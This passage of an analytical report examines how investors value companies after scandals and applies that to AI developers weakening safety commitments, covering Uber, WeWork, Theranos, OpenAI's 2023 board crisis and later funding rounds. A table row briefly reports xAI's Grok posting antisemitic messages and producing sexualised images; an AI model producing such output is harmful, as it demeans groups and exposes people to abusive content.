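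Maréchal and colleagues single out data breaches and healthcare companies, with average losses of 1.3% and 5.2%. Data breaches often hurt customers, so a larger loss would fit the pattern in the misconduct studies. But the t-statistic for data breaches was −1.9 or −2.1, depending on the method, in a table that tested 11 kinds of incident. The t-statistic for healthcare companies was −1.6, which falls short even on the ordinary significance test. Some earlier research they review found that companies had lower credit ratings or slower sales growth after cyberattacks, and that banks lost deposits after breaches.

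These doubts largely don't apply to the fraud results. Karpoff and colleagues measured 328 returns on the day of the first bad news, and 98.5% were negative. The average fall was 25%, which is too large to attribute to chance after any plausible correction. They also calculated their standard errors from returns on the event days, so their test already accounts for the extra volatility.

ESG studies that find effects of around 0.1% are much more exposed to error from correlated events. Muktadir-Al-Mukit's main t-statistics also allow for extra volatility, but they match the simple formula that treats all 44,859 events as independent. An average correlation of 0.0001 between events would shrink the t-statistic for the three-day loss from −3.8 to −1.6. The true average may be lower, because most pairs of events happened years apart and should be unrelated, but a safer test would allow for correlation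 between events in the same week and between repeated events at the same company. The 0.29% fall after hostile tweets needs the same check, because the shares of 100 large companies often move together.

Underestimated noise would cause a different problem for Karpoff and colleagues' pollution study. Its main conclusion is that companies suffered little or no reputational loss, but noisier measurements could have made a real loss harder to detect. The British finding about third parties has the same weakness because it comes from a small number of cases.

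### Applying the results to AI developers

An event study needs a share that trades every day, which rules out OpenAI for now. It also needs a long enough price history. Muktadir-Al-Mukit's design uses prices going back 300 trading days before each event, so it would work only for Anthropic news from about the end of January 2028 onward. A shorter estimation window would allow the study of earlier news but make the beta less reliable.

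A 0.1% loss, which is typical after ESG news, would have been about $1.3 billion at Anthropic's first closing price. The share is so volatile that a researcher could detect a 0.1% loss only by averaging tens of thousands of cases.

Most of the misconduct studies also concern companies that regulators or courts charged or found at fault. The fraud sample leaves out suspicions that came to nothing, which is one reason its losses are so large. Share prices fell 25% in a day when the first signs of those frauds appeared. They fell only 0.7% in a week after the average fraud report in Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data, which include minor allegations and news investors already knew. Regulators will rarely prosecute a developer for revising its safety policy, so the smaller figure is a more sensible starting point, though even that may be too high for a promise that protects only outsiders.

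Researchers also need to know the day investors learned something new. Karpoff and colleagues could identify and date the first sign of trouble in only 371 of 585 cases, even though these were prosecuted frauds. A safety commitment may weaken over many months without any announcement, as a team loses staff or tests get shorter. When a developer does publish a weaker policy, an event study doesn't capture whatever investors had already expected.

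## Private technology firms after governance scandals

Event studies don't work for companies without a daily share price. But a few private technology companies have sold shares at known prices before and after a scandal. Uber is the best-documented case, because it later listed on the stock market and had to publish the terms of these sales.

### Uber's two prices

In 2017 Uber faced federal criminal investigations, a large data breach and a lawsuit over trade secrets. In August the venture fund Benchmark, an early investor, sued to force Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, off the board. Reuters' *SoftBank is Now the Largest Stakeholder in Uber as Deal Closes* (2018) describes how a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank offered in November 2017 to buy a large stake and completed the purchase on 18 January 2018.

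The group bought most of its shares from employees and earlier investors at a valuation of $48 billion. It also bought $1.25 billion of new preferred shares from Uber at the old valuation of $68 billion. According to Uber's listing prospectus (Uber, 2019), investors had paid $48.77 a share in the previous round, which ran from December 2015 to February 2017.

| | Price per share | Shares | Cost |
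|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | $32.97 | 242.9 million | $8.01 billion |
| New preferred shares | $48.77 | 25.6 million | $1.25 billion |
| Whole purchase | $34.48 | 268.5 million | $9.26 billion |

The group therefore paid an average of 29% less than the previous round's price, and 32% less for the existing shares alone. If $32.97 a share meant a valuation of $48 billion, the average price of $34.48 meant about $50 billion. In *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group*, Newcomer (2018) quoted a source who put the blended valuation at about $54 billion, which is too high for these prices and share numbers.

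The new shares made up less than a tenth of the purchase, but they allowed Uber to keep its $68 billion valuation. They would have cost $405 million less at the lower price, so keeping the valuation added at most about 4% to what the buyers spent. Some of that extra money may have paid for the protections that come with preferred shares. The journalist Dan Primack told Cheddar that the unofficial reason for keeping the old price was that Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund had paid it. CNNMoney reported that SoftBank would invest at the $68 billion valuation only if existing shareholders sold it enough shares for a stake of at least 14%.

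The scandals can't explain the whole discount. Shareholders also blamed Uber's regulatory problems around the world and unproven services such as UberPool, according to Fortune (2017). Some of the regulatory problems came from Uber's own conduct, since London and other places had banned it mainly over how it screened drivers. Many sellers had also waited years to sell. They offered more shares than SoftBank would buy, and Kalanick, who wanted to sell half his stake, sold nearly a third for about $1.4 billion.

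The loss could also have been larger than 32%. The $48.77 price dated from as early as 2015, and if Uber's business had grown since then, its shares might have been worth more than that without the scandals.

The deal also changed how Uber was run. The board grew from 11 to 17 members, early shareholders lost their extra votes, and Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit. In May 2018 other investors offered $40 a share for existing stock, 21% more than SoftBank had paid. Uber went public at $45 a share in May 2019, 36% above SoftBank's price for existing shares and 8% below the pre-scandal price.

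This recovery suggests that investors saw much of the damage as temporary, but it could also have occurred because SoftBank had driven a hard bargain with sellers who needed cash. Uber sold more new shares at $48.77 later in 2018, but the buyers apparently included Toyota, which invested $500 million that August, according to Global Venturing. Carmakers have strategic reasons to invest in a ride-hailing company, so that price is weak evidence that Uber's reputation had recovered.

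### Scandals at weaker businesses

Zenefits gave small companies free software for managing employee benefits and sold them insurance. In February 2016 it removed its founder, Parker Conrad, after staff were found to have cheated on mandatory training for selling insurance. In June it agreed to change the terms of its $500 million funding round from 2015. BuzzFeed News' *Zenefits Slashes Valuation To $2 Billion In Deal With Big Investors* reports that the change cut the round's valuation from $4.5 billion to $2 billion and raised its investors' combined stake from about 11% to 25%.

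Nobody bought shares at Zenefits' new $2 billion valuation. Investors received a larger stake in return for giving up their right to sue, so the valuation partly reflected a legal settlement. The extra 14% of the company, worth about $280 million at that valuation, came at the expense of other shareholders. Common shareholders, mostly employees and founders, had their stakes diluted by 20%, according to BenefitsPRO (2016). Current employees received extra shares to make up for this. Former employees who had paid for shares at prices based on the old valuation did not, according to Fortune's *Will ex-Zenefits employees sue the company?* (2016).

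Zenefits was in trouble before Conrad left. It had hoped for $100 million of revenue by January 2016 but had reached only about $45 million in August 2015, according to Business Insider's *The $4.5 billion startup Zenefits has lost half of its value*. If the company was already worth only half of its $4.5 billion valuation, the repricing cut its value by only a further 11%. Quartz's *A scandal-ridden tech startup is slashing its valuation in half* adds that T. Rowe Price cut its valuations of many private technology companies by more than 15% around the start of 2016. Attributing the full 56% fall to the licensing scandal would therefore greatly exaggerate the scandal's effect.

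The valuation of WeWork, which rented out shared offices, fell much further. GlobeSt (2019) reported a valuation of $47 billion in January 2019, after an investment by SoftBank. When WeWork then tried to list its shares, its prospectus showed that it had heavy losses and that its founder, Adam Neumann, had great control over the company and had leased it buildings he partly owned. WeWork abandoned the listing in September. In October SoftBank agreed to a $9.5 billion rescue that valued the company at less than $8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank unveils US$9.5B WeWork rescue, gets 80% stake*.

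The rescue also used two prices. WeWork announced that SoftBank would invest $1.5 billion in the company at $11.60 a share and offer to buy up to $3 billion of other shareholders' stock at $19.19. In Uber's deal, by contrast, the company received the higher price. WeWork needed cash urgently and had little bargaining power. Mashayekhi (2019), in *WeWork’s Moment of Truth Approaches As Board Deliberates SoftBank, JPMorgan Financing Deals*, reported that WeWork's only other option was a package from JPMorgan.

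Some of SoftBank's earlier WeWork shares had protection against a fall in price. If the company later sold shares for less, each protected share would convert into more than one ordinary share. The usual formula is:

New conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + shares actually sold)

Suppose an investor paid $110 a share for protected shares. The company now has 400 million shares and sells another 120 million at $25, raising $3 billion. That money would have bought only 27.3 million shares at $110, so the conversion price of the protected shares falls to about $90. Each one converts into 1.22 ordinary shares, and the investor loses 72% instead of 77%. The extra shares dilute the other shareholders. Renaissance Capital estimated that this kind of protection could make SoftBank's stake worth 15% to 30% more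 in a low-priced listing.

WeWork's employees had no such protection. After the rescue, most held options to buy shares for more than the shares were worth, while Neumann stood to receive nearly $1.7 billion, according to Fortune (2019). His departure did not fix the business, and WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023, although the pandemic had also emptied many of its offices.

### Companies that collapsed after fraud

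Theranos claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014, but its technology did not work as promised. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how American regulators and then prosecutors charged its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2018. She was later sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. The company closed in 2018 and its shares became worthless.

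The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed even faster. Investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022, and it went bankrupt that November after secretly using customers' money to support an affiliated trading firm. FTX did have a working exchange, but it failed to protect the money customers had entrusted to it. New managers or a smaller board could not have rescued the shareholders of either company.

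### Which case a broken safety promise resembles

The size of the fall in each case broadly follows how much investors learned about the business itself.

| Company | What investors learned | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Managers had behaved badly, but the service was popular | $48.77 a share | $32.97 a share | −32% |
| Zenefits | Staff had broken licensing rules, and sales were far below target | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | −56% |
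| WeWork | The founder had conflicts of interest, and the company was running out of money | $47 billion | Under $8 billion | At least −83% |
| Theranos | The technology did not work | About $9 billion | Nothing | −100% |
| FTX | Customers' money was missing | $32 billion | Nothing | −100% |

Uber is the closest match for an AI developer that openly drops a safety promise, because the developer's product, like Uber's, still works as well as it did before. The developer's investors probably have less to worry about than Uber's did, because dropping a voluntary promise usually breaks no law, whereas Uber faced criminal investigations and bans from some of its markets.

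Uber's recovery may be a poor guide to how investors respond when an AI developer weakens its safety commitments. SoftBank could buy Uber shares at a discount, help end the fights on the board and profit as the company stabilized. An investor in a developer that dropped a safety commitment to grow faster may see nothing to repair, and restoring the commitment could even lower the value of the shares.

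A developer that secretly broke a safety commitment would be more like Zenefits. If investors learned after a funding round that the developer had skipped tests it claimed to run, they could demand more shares in return for not suing. That agreement would be good evidence that they thought the false claim had cost them money, even if the developer didn't publish a lower valuation.

Investors' response also depends on why the developer broke its promise. If it cut safety testing because it could no longer afford the computing power, investors would learn that it was short of money, as WeWork's investors did, and would probably care more about that than about the tests. Attributing the whole fall in value to the broken promise would then be a mistake, like blaming the licensing scandal for all of Zenefits' losses.

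A total collapse like Theranos's seems unlikely unless safety is what customers are paying for. A company that sold a model to hospitals by claiming it never revealed patients' records could lose its whole business if the claim proved false. But most customers of a large developer can see every day that its models work, and a false claim about tests for biological weapons wouldn't change how well they work.

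### Why venture investors miss or tolerate misconduct

Venture funds usually make most of their money from a few very successful companies, so strict supervision can seem unprofitable if it might drive founders away. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Ten fail completely, nine return the original money, and one returns $1 billion. If closer supervision saved half of the money in the failed companies, the fund would gain $50 million. But if strict terms created a 6% chance that the best founder would choose another investor, the fund would expect to lose $59 million in profit. Supervision would be profitable only if that chance were below about 5%, or if supervision also made the successful company more valuable.

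Dyck and colleagues tested several related explanations for fraud using 614 venture-backed American companies that had faced fraud allegations. They included lawsuits that courts had dismissed, since many fail for procedural reasons, and followed companies from their founding to the year the alleged fraud began. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, found that companies whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than other venture-backed companies. Detected fraud was still rare. On average, it began at about 0.07% of companies each year.

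Fraud was also more common at companies with many investors. Each additional investor was associated with an increase of about 8% in the likelihood of fraud, relative to the average. The association was about the same for an increase of 10 percentage points in the proportion of mutual funds, sovereign wealth funds and other investors that weren't independent venture funds. One explanation is that each investor leaves supervision to the others. The largest AI funding rounds have both features, although most of the companies in the study were much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

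Competition to invest also seems to weaken supervision. Dyck and colleagues found that companies that first raised venture money when valuations in their industry were high were more likely to commit fraud later. A one-standard-deviation rise in valuations was associated with a 27% higher rate of fraud. When valuations are high, investors may check companies less carefully or let founders keep more control to avoid losing the deal. To test whether high valuations were the cause, the researchers estimated the effect using earlier inflows into buyout funds, which tend to rise with venture funding but should have no direct link to fraud at startups. This produced a much larger estimate of 139%.

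Terms meant to protect investors can also backfire. Fraud was more common at companies that had guaranteed investors more than their money back. Such guarantees leave founders with little unless the company does extremely well, which may encourage them to gamble or lie. An investor worried about an AI developer's conduct might therefore make bad conduct more likely by asking for a larger guarantee. However, these results are correlations, and struggling companies may both accept harsher terms and have more reason to lie.

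Weak disclosure rules make misconduct at private companies harder to find. Pollman (2021) explains in *Private Company Lies* that the main American rule against securities fraud covers private companies as well as listed ones, but the authorities scrutinise private companies relatively lightly. Investors may know far less about a company than its managers do. Shareholders in private companies also find it harder to sue as a group. In the Theranos case, the court refused to presume that investors had relied on false statements through the share price, because the shares did not trade in an efficient market. Each investor in a private company may therefore have to prove that they relied on what the company said.

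Pollman notes that many private investors are sophisticated and can afford large losses, but the harm also reaches other shareholders and people outside the company. She argues for more public enforcement, and in a summary she adds that startups could give employees more information and gatekeepers could do more monitoring. Employees of an AI developer might want that information when deciding whether to accept shares as part of their pay.

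Founders accused of fraud also seem to face little punishment from venture investors. Dyck and colleagues matched each one with a similar founder who had never been accused of fraud. Over the following six years, the accused founders started slightly more venture-backed companies than the others, but the difference was negligible. This suggests that new investors either don't mind the accusations or think they can manage the risk.

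Investors face some legal risk of their own. A study by Cable and Strauss, reported in Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*, found that about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Those lawsuits cover many kinds of dispute, so the figure doesn't show that investors often face legal consequences for failing to supervise founders.

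This research applies most directly to developers that lie about safety. Dyck and colleagues excluded misconduct that involved no allegation of fraud, such as bribery and labour violations. Most of Uber's troubles therefore fall outside their study, and so would a developer's public decision to weaken its safety policy.

### Scandals that leave no price

People remember Uber and WeWork because the companies were famous and their valuations fell sharply. Few people would think to study a startup that behaved badly if its next investors still paid full price. Suppose 100 companies have scandals, and 90 lose 5% of their value while the other 10 lose 60%. The average loss is 10.5%, but someone who studied only those 10 would report 60%.

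Outsiders can also see a scandal's effect on a private company's value only if shares are sold while the effect lasts. Uber's lower price is known because SoftBank wanted a large stake while the company was in trouble. A company with plenty of cash could go two years without selling shares, recover, and never reveal a lower price. A company that couldn't find buyers might not reveal a price either, so some of the largest losses would go unseen.

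The data on fraud have similar gaps. Fraud was detected at about 1.9% of the venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million, and nobody knows how many more cases went unnoticed. To reduce this problem, Dyck and colleagues also examined recently listed companies, which regulators and lawyers look at more closely. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than other recently listed companies to face a shareholder lawsuit over events within two years of listing, after allowing for size, growth and industry. This comparison still leaves out companies that never listed.

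An unbiased study of AI developers would have to start with a list of changes to safety commitments, drawn up before looking at valuations and including changes that attracted no attention. It would also need to track each developer's value for long enough to see whether it recovered. Uber's share price was down 32% in January 2018, but only 8% by the time the company listed.

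## Investors and the reversal of OpenAI's board decision in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no vote over the nonprofit board that controlled the company, whereas Uber's investors could sue, bargain over board seats and refuse to buy shares until their demands were met. But after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's investors helped to bring him back within five days. Most of the evidence points to a dispute about Altman's honesty, and partly about whether the board could oversee the company at all, although people often describe his return as investors overruling safety.

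### What investors stood to lose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money by offering investors a share of its profits, up to a cap. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

Microsoft was by far the largest investor, having committed about $13 billion. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft's 2019 agreement gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. But Microsoft had no seat on the board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights".

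Venture funds had less power. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) names Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and a16z. Most of them had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion and gave them a share of profits but no control. By November, Thrive was leading another tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. At that price, the April stake would have been worth about $890 million, ignoring dilution and the profit cap, so the funds had a strong reason to oppose anything that endangered the company, whatever the board's motive.

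### From dismissal to return

The board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the directors' choice for interim chief executive, warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

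By the weekend, Microsoft was working with Thrive and Tiger Global to reinstate Altman, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO* reported that Sequoia was in touch with him and willing to support whatever he and Brockman chose to do. Altman was reportedly discussing a new AI venture at the time, so Sequoia might have ended up funding a competitor to OpenAI.

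On Saturday evening, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent Altman a plan for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

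Nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Thrive, Khosla and Tiger Global kept pressing for his return despite Microsoft's offer, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) reported that some investors had also taken legal advice and feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, but that it was unclear whether they would sue.

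OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on.

### How investors applied pressure without votes

Microsoft had not yet delivered most of the investment it had promised OpenAI. Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* that much of the latest investment would arrive in instalments, as cloud computing instead of cash. OpenAI needed that computing to train and run its models, so the directors had to consider what would happen if Microsoft stopped providing it.

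But Albergotti did not report that Microsoft had threatened to withhold anything, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff on Saturday that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. Microsoft would also have hurt itself by cutting OpenAI off, because it had built OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and GitHub. Microsoft had the right to keep running OpenAI's existing models but would have needed to develop their successors itself.

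An investor can also influence a company with money it has not yet promised. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to receive further investment from Microsoft. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation.

Microsoft's job offer pressured the board more directly, because it meant employees could leave together for Microsoft. Nadella later confirmed that hiring them and matching their pay and unvested shares would have cost about $25 billion. Siegler, citing a report in The Information, traces that figure to text messages from Lightcap. Lightcap put the cost at $29 billion if Microsoft also bought out Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

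The $25 billion was 29% of OpenAI's planned $86 billion valuation. For that sum, Microsoft could have hired most of the people who made OpenAI valuable, leaving the venture funds with claims on a company with few staff. This explains why the funds kept fighting for Altman's return after he had another job. Beltran (2023) reported that they feared OpenAI would become worthless if he went to Microsoft. Nadella didn't favour the move either. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

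The threat of a lawsuit was probably weaker than the staff's threat to leave within days, since a case could have taken years. Mathews reported that it was unclear what the investors would allege. The investors had also bought into a structure that openly gave them no control. Still, directors might have worried about the cost and publicity of defending themselves.

### The tender offer and the staff letter

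The pending tender offer gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive and other investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, possibly more, from current and former employees and earlier investors. If about 700 current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.4 million each. Sales by the other holders would have lowered that average.

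The Information's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reports that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. Shares worth $1 million at the $86 billion valuation would have sold for about $337,000 at April's valuation of $29 billion. The sale looked safe again that night, once staff were working to bring Altman back.

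Investors could influence employees without threatening anyone, by being unwilling to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation without Altman. Employees could work out that they stood to lose money from the board's decision, so their letter is not independent evidence of what they thought of it.

The tender offer doesn't fully explain the letter. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign out of loyalty. If money had been the only motive, employees with few shares should have been less willing to sign. But nearly everyone signed, so even comparing every employee's shareholding with whether they signed would do little to separate loyalty from money.

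*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) argued on the Sunday after Altman was fired that if he returned, he would probably have Nadella to thank, but this gives too little credit to the staff. Microsoft's money and computers would have been of little use to a company without researchers. Still, the staff's threat to leave was more believable because Microsoft had offered to employ them. Without that offer, many might have hesitated to give up unvested shares.

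### Choosing the new directors

Microsoft also influenced who joined the new board. On 21 November, Altman exchanged text messages with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible directors. GeekWire described an unredacted version of the messages, in which Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, a "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

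Musk's lawyers presented the messages as evidence that Microsoft had power over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The messages partly support both accounts. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Summers still got a seat. But Altman's question to the group, "can you guys live with it?", suggests that he did not want to go ahead without Microsoft's consent.

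Nadella also publicly sought a larger role. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) quotes him on 20 November saying "surprises are bad". But nine days later, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) reported that OpenAI's planned larger board would have no seats for Microsoft or any other investor. Investors did not gain the right to appoint new directors, although they had helped to remove the old ones.

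### What Microsoft's share price measured

Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on 17 November and rose 2.1% on 20 November to a record close of $377.44, about 0.4% above their price before the fall (CNN, 2023). Jones (2023) calculated that Microsoft had added $63 billion to its market value by midday on 20 November. The fall may reflect Altman's removal from OpenAI and the rise Microsoft's decision to hire him, but the price changes alone don't establish this.

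Some or all of Friday's 1.7% fall may have come before the news. The board told Altman of its decision at noon in California, or 3 p.m. in New York, so investors had at most an hour to react before the market closed.

Other shares also rose on Monday, so the table shows Microsoft's 2.1% rise minus the rise in each of three indexes. This assumes that Microsoft's shares normally move one-for-one with each index. The dollar figures use the $2.75 trillion market value that Albergotti reported.

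| Index | Rise on 20 November | Microsoft's extra rise | Value of the extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.74% | 1.36% | $37 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.13% | 0.97% | $27 billion |
| S&P 500 technology companies | 1.5% | 0.6% | $17 billion |

The first two index figures come from NBC Boston. The third comes from *Nasdaq leads Wall Street gains as Microsoft hits record* (Carew and Khandekar, 2023), which notes that Microsoft contributed more than any other company to the technology index's rise. Subtracting the index therefore removes some of the effect a researcher would want to measure. If Microsoft's daily abnormal return had a standard deviation of 1.5%, an extra rise of 0.97% would give a t-statistic of about 0.6, which chance could easily explain.

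Even an accurate measure would be of little use for judging OpenAI's value, because Microsoft could gain while OpenAI lost. On Monday, investors learned that Microsoft might get OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, which would have been terrible for OpenAI's other shareholders. Jones wrote that OpenAI looked like "an empty shell" that day. Anyone using Microsoft's share price to track OpenAI's value from day to day would have concluded that it had risen.

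Microsoft's size made its share price even less informative. Even if its interest had been worth half of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation, a 20% cut to that valuation would have lowered Microsoft's share price by only about 0.3%.

### Whether investors overruled safety

The board's public statement cited a lack of candour and did not mention safety. That Saturday, Lightcap told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He was one of the executives trying to resolve the crisis, so he had an interest in calming employees and investors.

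In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. OpenAI reported that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that the board's original statement was accurate and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

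An outside firm carried out the review of Altman's dismissal, which gave it some independence, but OpenAI published only a summary, and Taylor chaired the board at the time. In the text messages from November 2023, Altman had proposed Taylor for the board, and the plan was for Taylor to handle the investigation. As 9to5Mac (2024) pointed out, the published findings ruled out several theories without explaining why the directors had lost trust in Altman.

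In testimony in Musk's lawsuit, two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said they had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she wasn't surprised, but that the episode showed that OpenAI's processes for decisions affecting its mission were inadequate. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had for months discussed building a chat product.

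This testimony makes it harder to separate candour from safety, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe to release if it doesn't know the release is coming. But objecting to being kept uninformed is different from deciding that a particular model is too dangerous. WilmerHale's conclusion and the directors' complaints are compatible if the board was worried about its ability to supervise Altman and had no specific unsafe product in mind.

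Other witnesses described personal and managerial conflicts. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, and Murati said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an email to colleagues on the Sunday of the crisis, published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. Scott gave Microsoft's best understanding at the time, not a first-hand account of the board's discussions.

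Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, but his lawsuit did not settle the question. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The documents that became public are only a partial record, because Musk's side chose many of them.

Altman's return weakened the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which a nonprofit board would need if he ever refused to keep a safety commitment. Future directors would know that most of the staff might leave if they dismissed him. His return did not itself weaken any safety commitment, however, and investors do not appear to have overturned a decision to delay or restrict a model.

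Investors might have acted the same way if the board had removed Altman over safety. They began pressing for his return within about a day, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. However, Lightcap's assurance that safety was not involved had reached the press by Saturday afternoon, so investors could have believed they were opposing a badly handled personnel decision. Their conduct shows how strongly they wanted to keep the management and staff, but not how they would have weighed a warning about a dangerous model.

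### The price after Altman's return

The tender offer proceeded at the old valuation. The day after Altman's return, The Information reported that the sale would go ahead at $86 billion. OpenAI gave people an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to take part, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the sale's completion in February.

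Some investors dropped out after Altman's dismissal, but others took up their portion once he was back, according to TipRanks. The withdrawals are better evidence of investors' reaction than the unchanged price, because they show that at least a few investors were unwilling to buy at an $86 billion valuation during the crisis. Nobody bought shares between his dismissal and his return, so the size of any temporary discount is unknown.

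Investors could also have applied a lasting discount even though the price did not change. OpenAI and its investors had discussed the $86 billion figure by October 2023, four months before the sale closed. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, an average increase of nearly 50% every four months. A price agreed in October was therefore probably too low by February. Gulf News' *OpenAI deal lets employees sell shares at $86 billion valuation* reported that OpenAI had also discussed raising new money at a valuation above $100 billion. That would have been at least 16% more than the tender price, though new investors may have expected better rights than the tender's buyers received.

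Investors had learned that the board was willing to dismiss the chief executive without warning them, which would lower the price, and that it could not make the dismissal last, which would raise it. Suppose OpenAI was worth $100 billion with its leaders and staff and $20 billion without them. Investors who had put the chance of losing them at 5% would have valued the company at $96 billion. If the crisis raised their estimate to 10%, the value would fall to $92 billion, but if it convinced them that no board would try again and lowered the estimate to 1%, the value would rise to $99.2 billion. The tender price can't show which effect was larger.

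Later investors sought formal influence. In 2025, a funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit company by the end of the year. Microsoft, which had no formal say over Altman's dismissal in 2023, could have blocked this restructuring under the 2019 agreement.

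## Funding rounds after developers weakened their safety commitments

OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion. Three months later its long-term safety team broke up, and in 2025 OpenAI loosened its policy on dangerous models and restructured its business. By March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic and xAI have similar histories. The table gives the last valuation before each event and the first one after it.

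| Event | Last valuation before | First valuation after | Run rate before and after | Rival news in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breaks up its Superalignment team, May 2024 | $86 billion, February 2024 | $157 billion, October 2024 | About $2 billion, then $3.6 billion | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI loosens its Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | $300 billion, March 2025 | $500 billion, October 2025 | $4–6 billion, then $9–20 billion | Meta recruits OpenAI researchers; Anthropic raises money at $183 billion |
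| OpenAI completes its restructuring, October 2025 | $500 billion, October 2025 | $852 billion, March 2026 | $9–20 billion, then $24 billion | Google releases Gemini 3; Anthropic raises money at $380 billion |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | $380 billion, February 2026 | $965 billion, May 2026 | $14 billion, then over $47 billion | OpenAI raises $122 billion |
| xAI's Grok posts antisemitic messages, July 2025 | $113 billion including X, March 2025 | About $230 billion, January 2026 | Not published | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
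| Grok produces sexualised images, around January 2026 | About $230 billion, January 2026 | $250 billion, February 2026 | Not published | Reports that Anthropic is raising money |

The run rates are the published figures closest in time to each deal, and some date from months before or after it. All six valuations rose, but investors were paying more for AI companies throughout these two years, so the rises alone don't show what they thought about safety.

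### OpenAI's safety team and the $157 billion round

In 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. When it did, it publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, according to Lawfare. This was a promise to support research, so it is only loosely comparable to promises to test, restrict or delay a model, but it included a specific figure that outsiders could hold the company to.

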